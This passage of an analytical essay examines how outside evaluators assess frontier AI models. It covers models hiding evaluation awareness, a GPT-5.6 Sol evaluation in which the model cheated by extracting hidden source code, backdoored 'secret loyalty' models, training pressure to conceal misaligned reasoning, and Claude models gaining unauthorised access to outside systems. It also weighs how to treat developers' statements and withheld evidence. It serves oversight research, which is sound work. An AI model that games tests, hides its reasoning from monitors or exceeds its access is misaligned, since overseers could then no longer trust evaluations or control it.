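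Editing the chain of thought works only if the model writes its suspicion down. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) cites UK AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. An evaluator who relied on the written reasoning would have seen awareness appear to fall between the two models when it had risen.

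Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos Preview, described in a 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), was aware of being tested without saying so. A tool translated the model's activations just before each reply into short English descriptions. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed this awareness. A separate probe for it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

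Anthropic then tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. It recorded the model's activations on pairs of similar prompts, such as one in which an agent recognises a test and one in which it does not. It then subtracted a small multiple of the difference from the model's activations while the model ran. The model cooperated more with misuse as a result. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with this change, the model misbehaved less than an unmodified Claude Opus 4.6.

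These results suggest that test awareness was hiding a modest amount of misbehaviour, mostly a greater willingness to help with misuse. But Anthropic made the measurements itself, on an early version of the model. Steering also suppresses only the awareness that the prompt pairs captured, so the model may still have recognised some tests. Apollo Research, which would benefit as an evaluator, asks that outside evaluators receive a version of the model that they can steer in the same way. They could then check such results without holding the weights.

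Simpler methods can sometimes achieve part of what access to a model's internals allows. In a model built for studying test awareness, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that changing the system prompt altered the model's behaviour more than steering its activations did. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated its signs of awareness, though this might not work on a more suspicious model.

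An easier method for outsiders is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, but it measured the effect of test awareness using only queries.

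Measuring how often a model is aware of being tested is less useful without measuring how that awareness changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a review of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, reports that test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The figure came from white-box tools, but cheema found almost nothing in the card about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit results. White-box readings can also be wrong about awareness itself. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that probes may react to the format of a prompt instead. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment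 because the model so often said it was being tested.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

More access doesn't help much when the test fails. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with more access than most outsiders get. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without its guardrails, the raw chain of thought, answers to a risk questionnaire and information about internal incidents. METR does not list weights or activations among what it received.

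METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of a software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. But in METR's standard set-up, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

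| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Access to the model's activations would probably not have settled whether it could have solved the tasks honestly, because it had not tried to on the runs where it cheated. Tasks that were harder to cheat on would have helped more.

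METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also considered the incident reports. The model's misbehaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI had caught and reported it, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that a later model with a cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal pre-release test does not provide.

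So METR's verdict rested more on information from OpenAI than on the main test. OpenAI shared that information on the condition that it approve the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that rested on confidential material. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What each kind of access has added

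Researchers have tested access to information about how a developer built a model less than access to the model itself. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician in harmful ways under narrow conditions. Using five kinds of query, an auditor found nothing unless it already knew which politician to ask about, and even then it succeeded in at most 17% of attempts. An AI model that read 100 random training conversations did better. When one in eight training conversations was planted, it gave its highest warning to seven of the 100, five of which were planted. When one in 32 was planted, it gave that warning to three, one of which was planted.

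One correct warning can be enough to start an investigation. But a sample of 100 documents would almost certainly miss a few planted ones in a frontier developer's far larger training data. Lamerton and Roger also caution that an attacker could disguise the data. They did not try white-box methods on the same models, so their study doesn't show whether the weights would have helped an auditor as much as the data did.

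| Access | What experiments have shown | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible control of prompts and replies | Raised an AI auditor's success from 35.5% to as much as 58.0% | That the gain carries over to closed frontier models |
| Raw or editable chain of thought | Showed that test-aware reasoning lowered o3's rate of covert actions | That future models will keep writing such reasoning down |
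| Fine-tuning | Restored full performance in both sandbagging models of the final game | That it works on a model that holds back for reasons of its own |
| Activations | Revealed unspoken test awareness; helped find some planted faults and hindered the search for others | That outside evaluators who have them reach more accurate verdicts |
| Training data | Exposed planted examples where queries found nothing | That it works at the scale of a frontier model |
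| Internal test results and incident reports | Informed METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, with no way to check its accuracy | That evaluators can detect what a developer leaves out |

Access to the chain of thought may lose its value first. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. If models write down less of the reasoning that matters, evaluators will rely more on activations, where false alarms remain a problem.

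The case for giving evaluators long-term access to a developer's records still rests mostly on argument. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model: that training did not reward it for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that it never tried to do so during internal use, and that its overseers would notice if it reasoned about doing so. The claims about training and internal use concern past events, so no test of the finished model can establish them, however deep the access. Evaluators therefore need the records to check those two claims, but nobody has yet measured how often outsiders who read the records would catch a false claim.

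Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce false negatives, where an evaluator misses a real danger. The verdict on Cedar supports this, but the verdict on Oak suggests that a new tool can also mislead. A proper test would give separate teams the same models and equal time but different access, and would include honest models so that false alarms count against a team. AuditBench comes closest, but its auditors were AI agents and none of its models was a frontier system.

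## When can an evaluator rely on the developer's own statements?

METR relied largely on what OpenAI told it when judging GPT-5.6 Sol. It had begun to collect such statements systematically a year earlier, when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. In that evaluation, METR concluded that GPT-5 and modestly improved successors were unlikely to take over AI research or to keep themselves running outside human control. It based this conclusion on the model's task scores and its chain of thought, which METR used an AI monitor to search for signs of sandbagging. Both kinds of evidence could mislead if OpenAI had trained the model in certain ways, and METR could not inspect the training.

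METR listed the assumptions its argument depended on in an assurance checklist and asked OpenAI to respond to them. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the scores and the monitoring results were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later explained that the published evaluation left out some details and the checklist's specific wording, and that leaving these out did not affect METR's conclusions. But without that wording, readers could not see how firmly OpenAI had committed itself.

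METR disclosed details of its exchange with OpenAI when it evaluated the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It sent OpenAI its checklist on 5 November, received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November and shared a draft of its findings on 14 November. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true.

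How much an evaluator can learn from reading the chain of thought depends on whether the developer is right that training has not taught the model to hide its reasoning. METR examined 81 transcripts and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. In an earlier test, its monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning. If an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is sandbagging, and would catch it 79% of the time with no false alarms, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 2%. But if training has taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, finding nothing provides no evidence, and the suspicion stays at 10%. An evaluator who is 80% sure of the developer's statement should end up at about 4%, and one who is 50% sure at about 6%.

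METR assumed that the statement was true, which amounts to taking the most favourable of these figures. It admitted that its evidence against sandbagging was weak, and gave more weight to the model's unremarkable scores, which fitted the trend of earlier models.

### The checklist in Anthropic's pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the checklist of assumptions METR sent to Anthropic, but not the answers. Anthropic had to say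 whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why.

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| No training silently reduced abilities related to autonomy or AI research | Low scores may reflect suppressed abilities that further training could bring back |
| Training never directly penalised the model for reasoning about scheming, sandbagging or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought | Innocent-looking reasoning may be a trained habit, and monitors that read it lose much of their value |
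| The model does not perform especially large amounts of computation between the words it writes | It may be able to plan without leaving anything to read |
| Nobody saw the model sandbag at any point in training, and monitoring that should have detected sandbagging was running | Test scores may understate what the model can do |

The item on sandbagging is well drafted because it covers whether Anthropic looked for sandbagging as well as whether it found any. If the clause on monitoring were missing, Anthropic could have truthfully confirmed the item without looking. Other items cover only whether Anthropic knows of any reason to distrust something, such as the model's performance in tests. Anthropic also confirms, in a catch-all item, that it has withheld nothing researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. This covers questions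 METR did not think to ask, but the answer would be hard to prove false because people can disagree about what is essential.

### How METR checked the answers

METR reports that it asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the company's answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. METR does not say whether Anthropic agreed.

METR also asked for more detail on five subjects: how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, training pressure on the chain of thought, and whistleblowing. Anthropic supplied evidence on the monitors and the persona. It also explained how it had estimated the growth in computing power, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. Anthropic allowed METR to talk to an outside source, Apollo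 Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them and so could not repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers.

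Interviewing only one employee is a weak check. If one in five knowledgeable employees is aware of a false answer and would say so, there is an 80% chance that one interviewee picked at random won't reveal it, but only about an 11% chance that none of ten will. Volunteers are not a random sample, because an employer's open call may attract people who are comfortable with its position, although it could also attract someone with a complaint.

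### The correction on chain-of-thought training

One of METR's follow-up questions did reveal a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked about the extent of this pressure, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR wrote in its final review that there had been pressure to hide misaligned reasoning "to a limited extent".

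A model penalised for writing about misbehaviour may stop writing about it and go on misbehaving. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was very unlikely to conceal a dangerous motive, partly because it would have to work out how to do so without written reasoning. METR objected that the model might not need a written plan, because concealment might come intuitively or training might have taught it. METR classed this as a significant issue but still agreed that the risk was low, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Bowman and colleagues say that the review process supported changes to training meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

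METR does not mention having any evidence that the first answer was wrong. It asked how much pressure there had been, and Anthropic had to look more closely to answer. Nothing suggests that the company had lied, and it reported a finding that weakened its own case. One changed answer among five follow-ups is too little evidence to estimate how often such answers are wrong, but it is a reason to put less trust in the answers METR accepted without following up.

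The subject came up again in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi summarizes one section as saying that chains of thought were exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

### What makes a statement worth more

Precise wording helps most, because nobody can show that a vague statement is false. "Negligible pressure" could mean almost anything. If a developer instead gives the share of training runs in which a grader saw the chain of thought, someone with access to its logs can check the figure. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly.

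Imprecise wording can also mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An evaluator would have learned more by asking for the estimate and its range than by asking Anthropic to confirm that the factor was below two.

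It also helps if a named person takes responsibility for the statement. Someone who has to sign is more likely to check with colleagues first, and the evaluator knows whom to question later. Anthropic named the people who wrote its pilot report and those who wrote the internal review of it, but METR does not say who took responsibility for the answers to the checklist.

A penalty for false statements discourages lying. METR mentions a mutual nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, but no penalty for a false answer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably cover an honest mistake like Anthropic's. Penalties may also make answers vaguer, since a company's lawyers will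 prefer "we are not aware of any" to a plain "no". An evaluator should therefore settle the wording of the questions before the developer's lawyers start drafting answers.

Employees can expose a false statement if they know about it and can safely speak. METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report, and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing severe risks). This reply does not cover complaints from employees who found the report misleading but saw no breach of the policy, or complaints made to somebody outside the company. The California act protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or within the company, but it does not list private evaluators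 among the protected recipients. An employee who contradicts the company in an interview with METR may therefore need protection in the contract between METR and the company.

A 2026 Anthropic survey suggests why evaluators should question a developer's staff directly. The company relied mainly on this survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate its research. It reported that none of them believed better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* warned that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. The five may instead have misunderstood the question at first, and an outsider who interviewed them confidentially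 could have found out which explanation was right.

A developer has more reason to be careful about a statement if someone may later discover that it was false. The public will eventually notice if a released model is far more capable than its developer claimed, but a false statement about training may never be discovered if the evidence stays in internal records. An evaluator who accepts a statement about training should therefore ask the developer to keep the relevant records and let a later evaluator read them.

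### What the developer does not know

None of these safeguards helps when nobody at the company knows the truth. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

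METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February and March, after the fourth incident had happened and months before Anthropic found it. METR's list of the model's known misbehaviour does not include the incident. If METR had asked then whether the model had ever broken into an outside system, Anthropic could have honestly answered no. As with the chain-of-thought correction, Anthropic found its own mistake because it was preparing something for METR. Asking for the underlying records can reveal errors that a request for confirmation would miss, even before the evaluator reads the records.

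Other gaps in Anthropic's knowledge came out in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* illustrates how much activity can escape a company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

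Evaluators can partly allow for what a developer doesn't know by asking how thoroughly it looked for incidents. In March, Anthropic's monitoring covered about 10% of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent. If the company chose those sessions at random, it had a 90% chance of missing any given incident and a 59% chance of missing all of five separate ones. A report of no incidents would then be weak evidence that there were none. METR recommended extending the monitoring to nearly all sessions.

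### How METR's method changed in 2026

For its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about specific passages, and some questions led to several rounds of messages. The review doesn't describe a checklist or interviews with staff. METR withdrew or downgraded some objections because of what Anthropic told it privately. For example, METR had wanted evidence on whether the model writes down its reasoning when it decides to cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally does, and METR dropped the objection.

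Questions about specific passages produce more precise answers than a general checklist, but METR still had to take many of the answers on trust. Some answers counted against the company. Anthropic said that its scan for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power had failed on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check found nothing worse among those. It also admitted to methodological problems in a test of covert sabotage and said that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to carry out covert sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

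METR continued to use written assurances with OpenAI, which in June gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot study of four developers. The October review of Anthropic involved less checking than the 2025 pilot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. They could look for weak arguments in the report but had little means of checking its facts.

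In November METR relied much less on Anthropic's own summary. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the private report and extensive other unpublished data. METR could therefore form its own view of the evidence, though it still depended on Anthropic to supply it. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

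## What should be inferred when evidence is withheld?

METR could form its own view of Anthropic's evidence in November because Anthropic shared it. Developers often don't share their evidence, and the evaluator must then decide whether its absence is a reason to think the model is more dangerous, which depends on why the evidence is missing.

A developer may not disclose evidence because it never ran the test, because nobody has examined the evidence it holds, or because it read the evidence and decided to withhold it. Anthropic, for example, held the transcripts of its fourth security incident for months before anyone examined them. The content of the evidence can have influenced the developer's decision only in the third case. But a developer can also avoid a test because its staff expect a bad result, so a missing test is somewhat suspicious if the test is easy to run and competitors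 usually run it.

An outsider who asks for a test report and gets nothing often can't tell why. It helps to ask separately whether the test was run and whether anyone has read the results, because a developer that can honestly refuse to share a report would have to lie to deny that it exists.

### How much a refusal should change the estimate

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and asks for an internal report that would settle the matter, but the developer refuses. Suppose also that developers withhold 90% of the reports that show danger. To work out what the refusal implies, the evaluator also needs to know how often developers withhold reports that show no danger.

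Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and developers withhold the reports on 90 of them. If developers also withhold the reports on 810 of the other 900 models, dangerous models account for 90 of the 900 withheld reports, or 10%. That is the same as their share of all 1,000 models, so the evaluator learns nothing from a refusal. If developers withhold fewer of the good reports, dangerous models make up a larger share of the refusals.

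| Share of good reports withheld | Refusals, safe models | Refusals, dangerous models | Chance that a refusal concerns a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 90 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 90 | 17% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds of danger after a refusal equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the two withholding rates. Here the odds start at 1 to 9, and the ratios are 1, 1.8 and 9. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence of danger when it comes from a developer that is usually open than from one that shares nothing. Unfortunately, this means a developer can make its refusals uninformative by refusing everything.

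Few real reports would settle whether a model is dangerous. Suppose that 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones have a bad report, and that developers withhold 90% of bad reports and 10% of good ones. Developers then refuse 58% of requests for reports on dangerous models and 18% of requests for reports on safe ones. A refusal raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 26%. It would rise to 50% if all dangerous models and no safe ones had bad reports.

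Evaluators should be careful about treating several refusals as separate evidence. Five independent refusals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would raise a 10% estimate to about 68%. If all five follow from one decision by the company's lawyers, they count as a single refusal and raise the estimate to about 17%.

Evaluators have no measurements of how often AI developers withhold evidence, so they have to guess from how the developer handled similar reports and what its competitors do. It is worth trying several guesses to see how much the answer depends on them.

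### A higher estimate or a wider range

Even if a refusal to share a report leaves the evaluator's estimate at 10%, the evaluator loses information that would have moved it close to 0% or 100%. A regulator therefore has more reason to wait for further evidence when one missing document could overturn the estimate than when the evaluator has already read everything.

If an evaluator sends 1,000 queries and gets no harmful reply, the rule of three allows a true failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000. A clean run of 100,000 similar queries by the developer would lower that limit to 3 in 100,000. If the developer keeps all such runs secret, good or bad, the evaluator has no reason to think harm more likely than before, but the limit stays a hundred times higher than it would be with the developer's evidence. If the developer normally publishes its clean runs and withholds only this one, the evaluator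 should also raise its estimate of the failure rate.

### The argument that silence means the worst

Economists have described conditions under which a seller gains nothing by staying silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may be vague about the number or leave it out, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers can infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box without a label must be empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to state the exact number.

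This argument is called unravelling because the silent group keeps losing its best members. Sellers with 100 apples label their boxes to get the full price. Those with 99 are then the best of the silent group, so they gain by labelling theirs, and so on down to zero.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses persuasion games, in which an interested party selectively gives facts to a decision-maker. In one of its examples, a regulated firm deals with its regulator. Once each side has adjusted to the other, the regulator is extremely sceptical about anything missing, and the firm discloses everything. If AI worked this way, developers of safe models would publish their test results without any law requiring it, and regulators could presume the worst about developers who did not publish.

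Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, say 10 out of 200. The seller then presents the ten most favourable, and the buyer should assume that none of the other 190 is better than the worst of those ten. An evaluator who has time to read only ten of 200 test reports is in a similar position if the developer picks them. Picking them at random would be better, because if a fifth of the reports were bad, a random ten would include at least one bad report about nine times in ten.

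Unravelling happens only under strict conditions. In Grossman's version, the seller cannot lie, buyers can check the claim afterwards at no cost, and they know the seller knows the number. Milgrom's version requires free communication and a buyer who can detect that the seller is holding something back. Evaluations of frontier AI rarely meet any of these conditions. Grossman suggested that where buyers cannot check quality, a seller can offer a warranty against breakdown instead, and buyers can distrust anyone who offers less than a full one. But no developer could credibly offer a full warranty against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

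### Why developers of safe models may stay silent too

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia modelled how managers disclose news when disclosure has a cost. According to Zhu's summary in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015), managers in the model release news above a certain threshold of quality and withhold the rest.

In the apple example, suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and labelling it costs the seller the price of ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then leave the label off, and buyers value an unlabelled box at ten apples, the average for that group. A seller with 19 apples would have the value of only nine left after paying for a label. A missing label still lowers buyers' estimate from 50 apples, the average for all boxes, to ten, but it no longer means that the box is empty. If labelling cost as much as 50 apples, nobody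 would do it, and buyers could infer nothing from a missing label.

AI developers may refuse to share evidence because doing so takes staff time and could leak trade secrets. These reasons apply about equally whether the evidence is favorable or damaging, so they make a refusal less suspicious. The prospect of losing sales over a damaging finding makes a refusal more suspicious, because only developers with damaging evidence have that reason to refuse.

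Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders don't know whether a manager has any information, so they can't tell a silent manager with bad news from one with no news. Suppose labels are free again, but a quarter of the apple sellers don't know what is in their boxes. The other sellers stay silent if they have fewer than about 33 apples, and buyers value an unlabelled box at about 33. Half of the silent sellers are then hiding a poor box, and the rest don't know what is in theirs.

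Some developers never run a given test, so when a developer reports no result, evaluators can't tell whether it skipped the test or ran it and disliked the result. Evaluators can remove much of this uncertainty by having developers commit in advance to a list of tests. If a developer then reports no result for a listed test, it has either failed to run the test as promised or withheld the result.

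Withholding evidence also benefits the sender when the audience is too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been shown. In the apple example, if buyers ignored the missing label and paid for 50 apples, every seller with fewer than 50 would stay silent, and the buyers would get about 25 on average.

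AI evaluators seldom learn what a withheld report contained, so they get little feedback on their inferences. One exception is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the private estimate of the research speed-up was less reassuring than the public wording. Evaluators would need many such comparisons to estimate how often withheld evidence is less reassuring than what is published.

### When courts and trade authorities hold silence against a party

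An English court faced this problem in 1722, in *Armory v Delamirie*. A chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel set in a ring and taken it to a goldsmith's shop for a valuation. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stone and gave back the empty setting. The boy sued, but without the jewel nobody could say exactly what it was worth. According to the report of the case quoted by the Legal Action Group, members of the trade testified to the value of the finest jewel that would fit the socket. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should "presume the strongest against him", and the jury awarded the value of the finest jewel.

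The presumption concerned only the jewel's value, the goldsmith could have avoided it by producing the stone, and the size of the socket limited how large the stone could be presumed to be. Everything else known about an AI model can similarly limit what an evaluator presumes. If a developer withholds a report on cyberattacks, but the model fails simple hacking tasks even when skilled testers try hard to get the best out of it, the evaluator should not presume that the model could shut down a power grid.

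The jury's award was also higher than a best guess would have been, since most jewels that fit a given socket are not of the finest quality. The rule kept the goldsmith from profiting from his own wrongdoing. An evaluator estimating a probability has no such purpose, and should not presume the worst merely to punish a refusal.

American federal courts require more than negligence before they infer that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, appeals courts had disagreed about whether negligence was enough. A revised rule then required proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, though it left the law on physical evidence unchanged. Logikcull, a legal software company, quotes the official explanation that even gross negligence "does not logically support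 that inference". A careless company loses favorable and unfavorable records about equally often, so the loss is no evidence of what they contained.

In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a man who accused police officers of excessive force wanted the jury to be allowed to hold a missing video of his tasing against them. A federal appeals court held that a judge or jury must first find it more likely than not that a party meant to deprive him of the video. Intent is hard to prove, and the National Law Review reports that some courts still impose such penalties on circumstantial evidence of intent or for gross negligence. A developer's logs and transcripts are electronic, so this intent requirement would normally apply if they disappeared during a federal civil case.

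Trade investigators have more in common with AI evaluators, because they need records from foreign companies and usually cannot force those companies to cooperate. They ask an exporter for its prices and costs to find out whether it is "dumping", which usually means selling abroad for less than at home. Under the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement, they may base their decision on the "facts available" if the exporter refuses necessary information, fails to provide it within a reasonable time or significantly impedes the investigation. These facts can include figures from the industry that complained, and the result may be worse for the exporter than if it had cooperated.

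The investigators should also specify what they need and warn the exporter what will happen if it does not answer. They should check second-hand figures against independent sources where they can, and they should not discard imperfect records from an exporter that did its best. They must protect information that the exporter shows good cause to keep confidential, so confidentiality is a weak excuse for withholding it.

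Under American trade law, officials may use other facts to fill the gap whenever necessary information is missing, but they may choose facts unfavourable to an exporter only if it failed to cooperate to the best of its ability. In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court held that this failure need not be intentional and that poor record-keeping can be enough. Carelessness can therefore count against an exporter, although it would not count against a party that lost electronic records in an ordinary lawsuit. The trade rule makes sense as a way to encourage cooperation, but an evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model is should follow the logic of the lawsuit rule.

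### Refusing the weights and refusing a document

A developer may refuse to give an evaluator a model's weights because its security policy forbids giving any model's weights to outsiders. The developer plainly has the weights and the evaluator has clearly asked for them, but if the policy is older than the model, nothing about this model can have influenced it. If developers with such policies refuse 99% of requests, whether the model is dangerous or safe, an evaluator who saw a 10% chance of danger before the refusal should still see a 10% chance after it. The policy also has an obvious purpose other than hiding evidence, and other developers of closed models refuse too. The evaluator remains uncertain, however, because they still cannot rule out a hidden backdoor.

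A refusal could be stronger evidence if the evaluator offers to work on the developer's premises, since the risk of theft then explains much less of it. Suppose developers turn down this offer for 60% of dangerous models and, because supervising visitors takes staff time, for 30% of safe ones. A refusal would then raise the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 18%. It would also matter if the developer had let the same evaluator inspect last year's model but not this year's, and the evaluator should ask what has changed.

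A refusal to share one document can be much more telling. Suppose a developer withholds the full report of an internal sabotage test, although its competitors show the same evaluator theirs under a confidentiality agreement. This suggests that a developer can share such a report without too much harm to its business. If the developer has also shared its reports on other tests, it can't explain the refusal as general policy. In these circumstances, developers would seldom withhold a good report. If they withhold 10% of good reports and 90% of bad ones, an evaluator who initially saw a 10% chance that the report was bad should raise that estimate to 50%.

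The evaluator should first do what trade investigators must do: confirm that the report exists, state exactly what is needed, give the developer time to explain and offer to read the report under supervision. If the developer answers that its report, unlike the others, contains working attack code, that is a good reason to remove the code but not to withhold the scores. The evaluator should also check what competitors shared. If some of them handed over damaging reports, developers probably withhold bad reports less than 90% of the time. If they withhold 50% of bad reports and 10% of good ones, the refusal raises the estimated chance that this report is bad to only about 36%.

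If withholding a document raises the evaluator's estimate of risk, the increase should apply to the danger the document covers. A withheld sabotage report is no reason to think a model is more likely to help with biological weapons, unless the refusal also gives the evaluator reason to doubt the developer's claims about that danger.

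## Should missing access shift the burden of proof to the developer?

Even after evaluators have inferred what they can from a developer's refusal to grant access, they may still be very unsure how risky the model is, and somebody has to decide whether to release it. Lawyers handle such doubt by assigning a burden of proof, which has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence on a question. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question undecided. A law could require a developer to hand over its sabotage tests but leave the burden of persuasion with the regulator. The developer could then release the model even if the tests were inconclusive. If the developer bore the burden of persuasion, inconclusive tests would block the release.

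### Why the allocation matters

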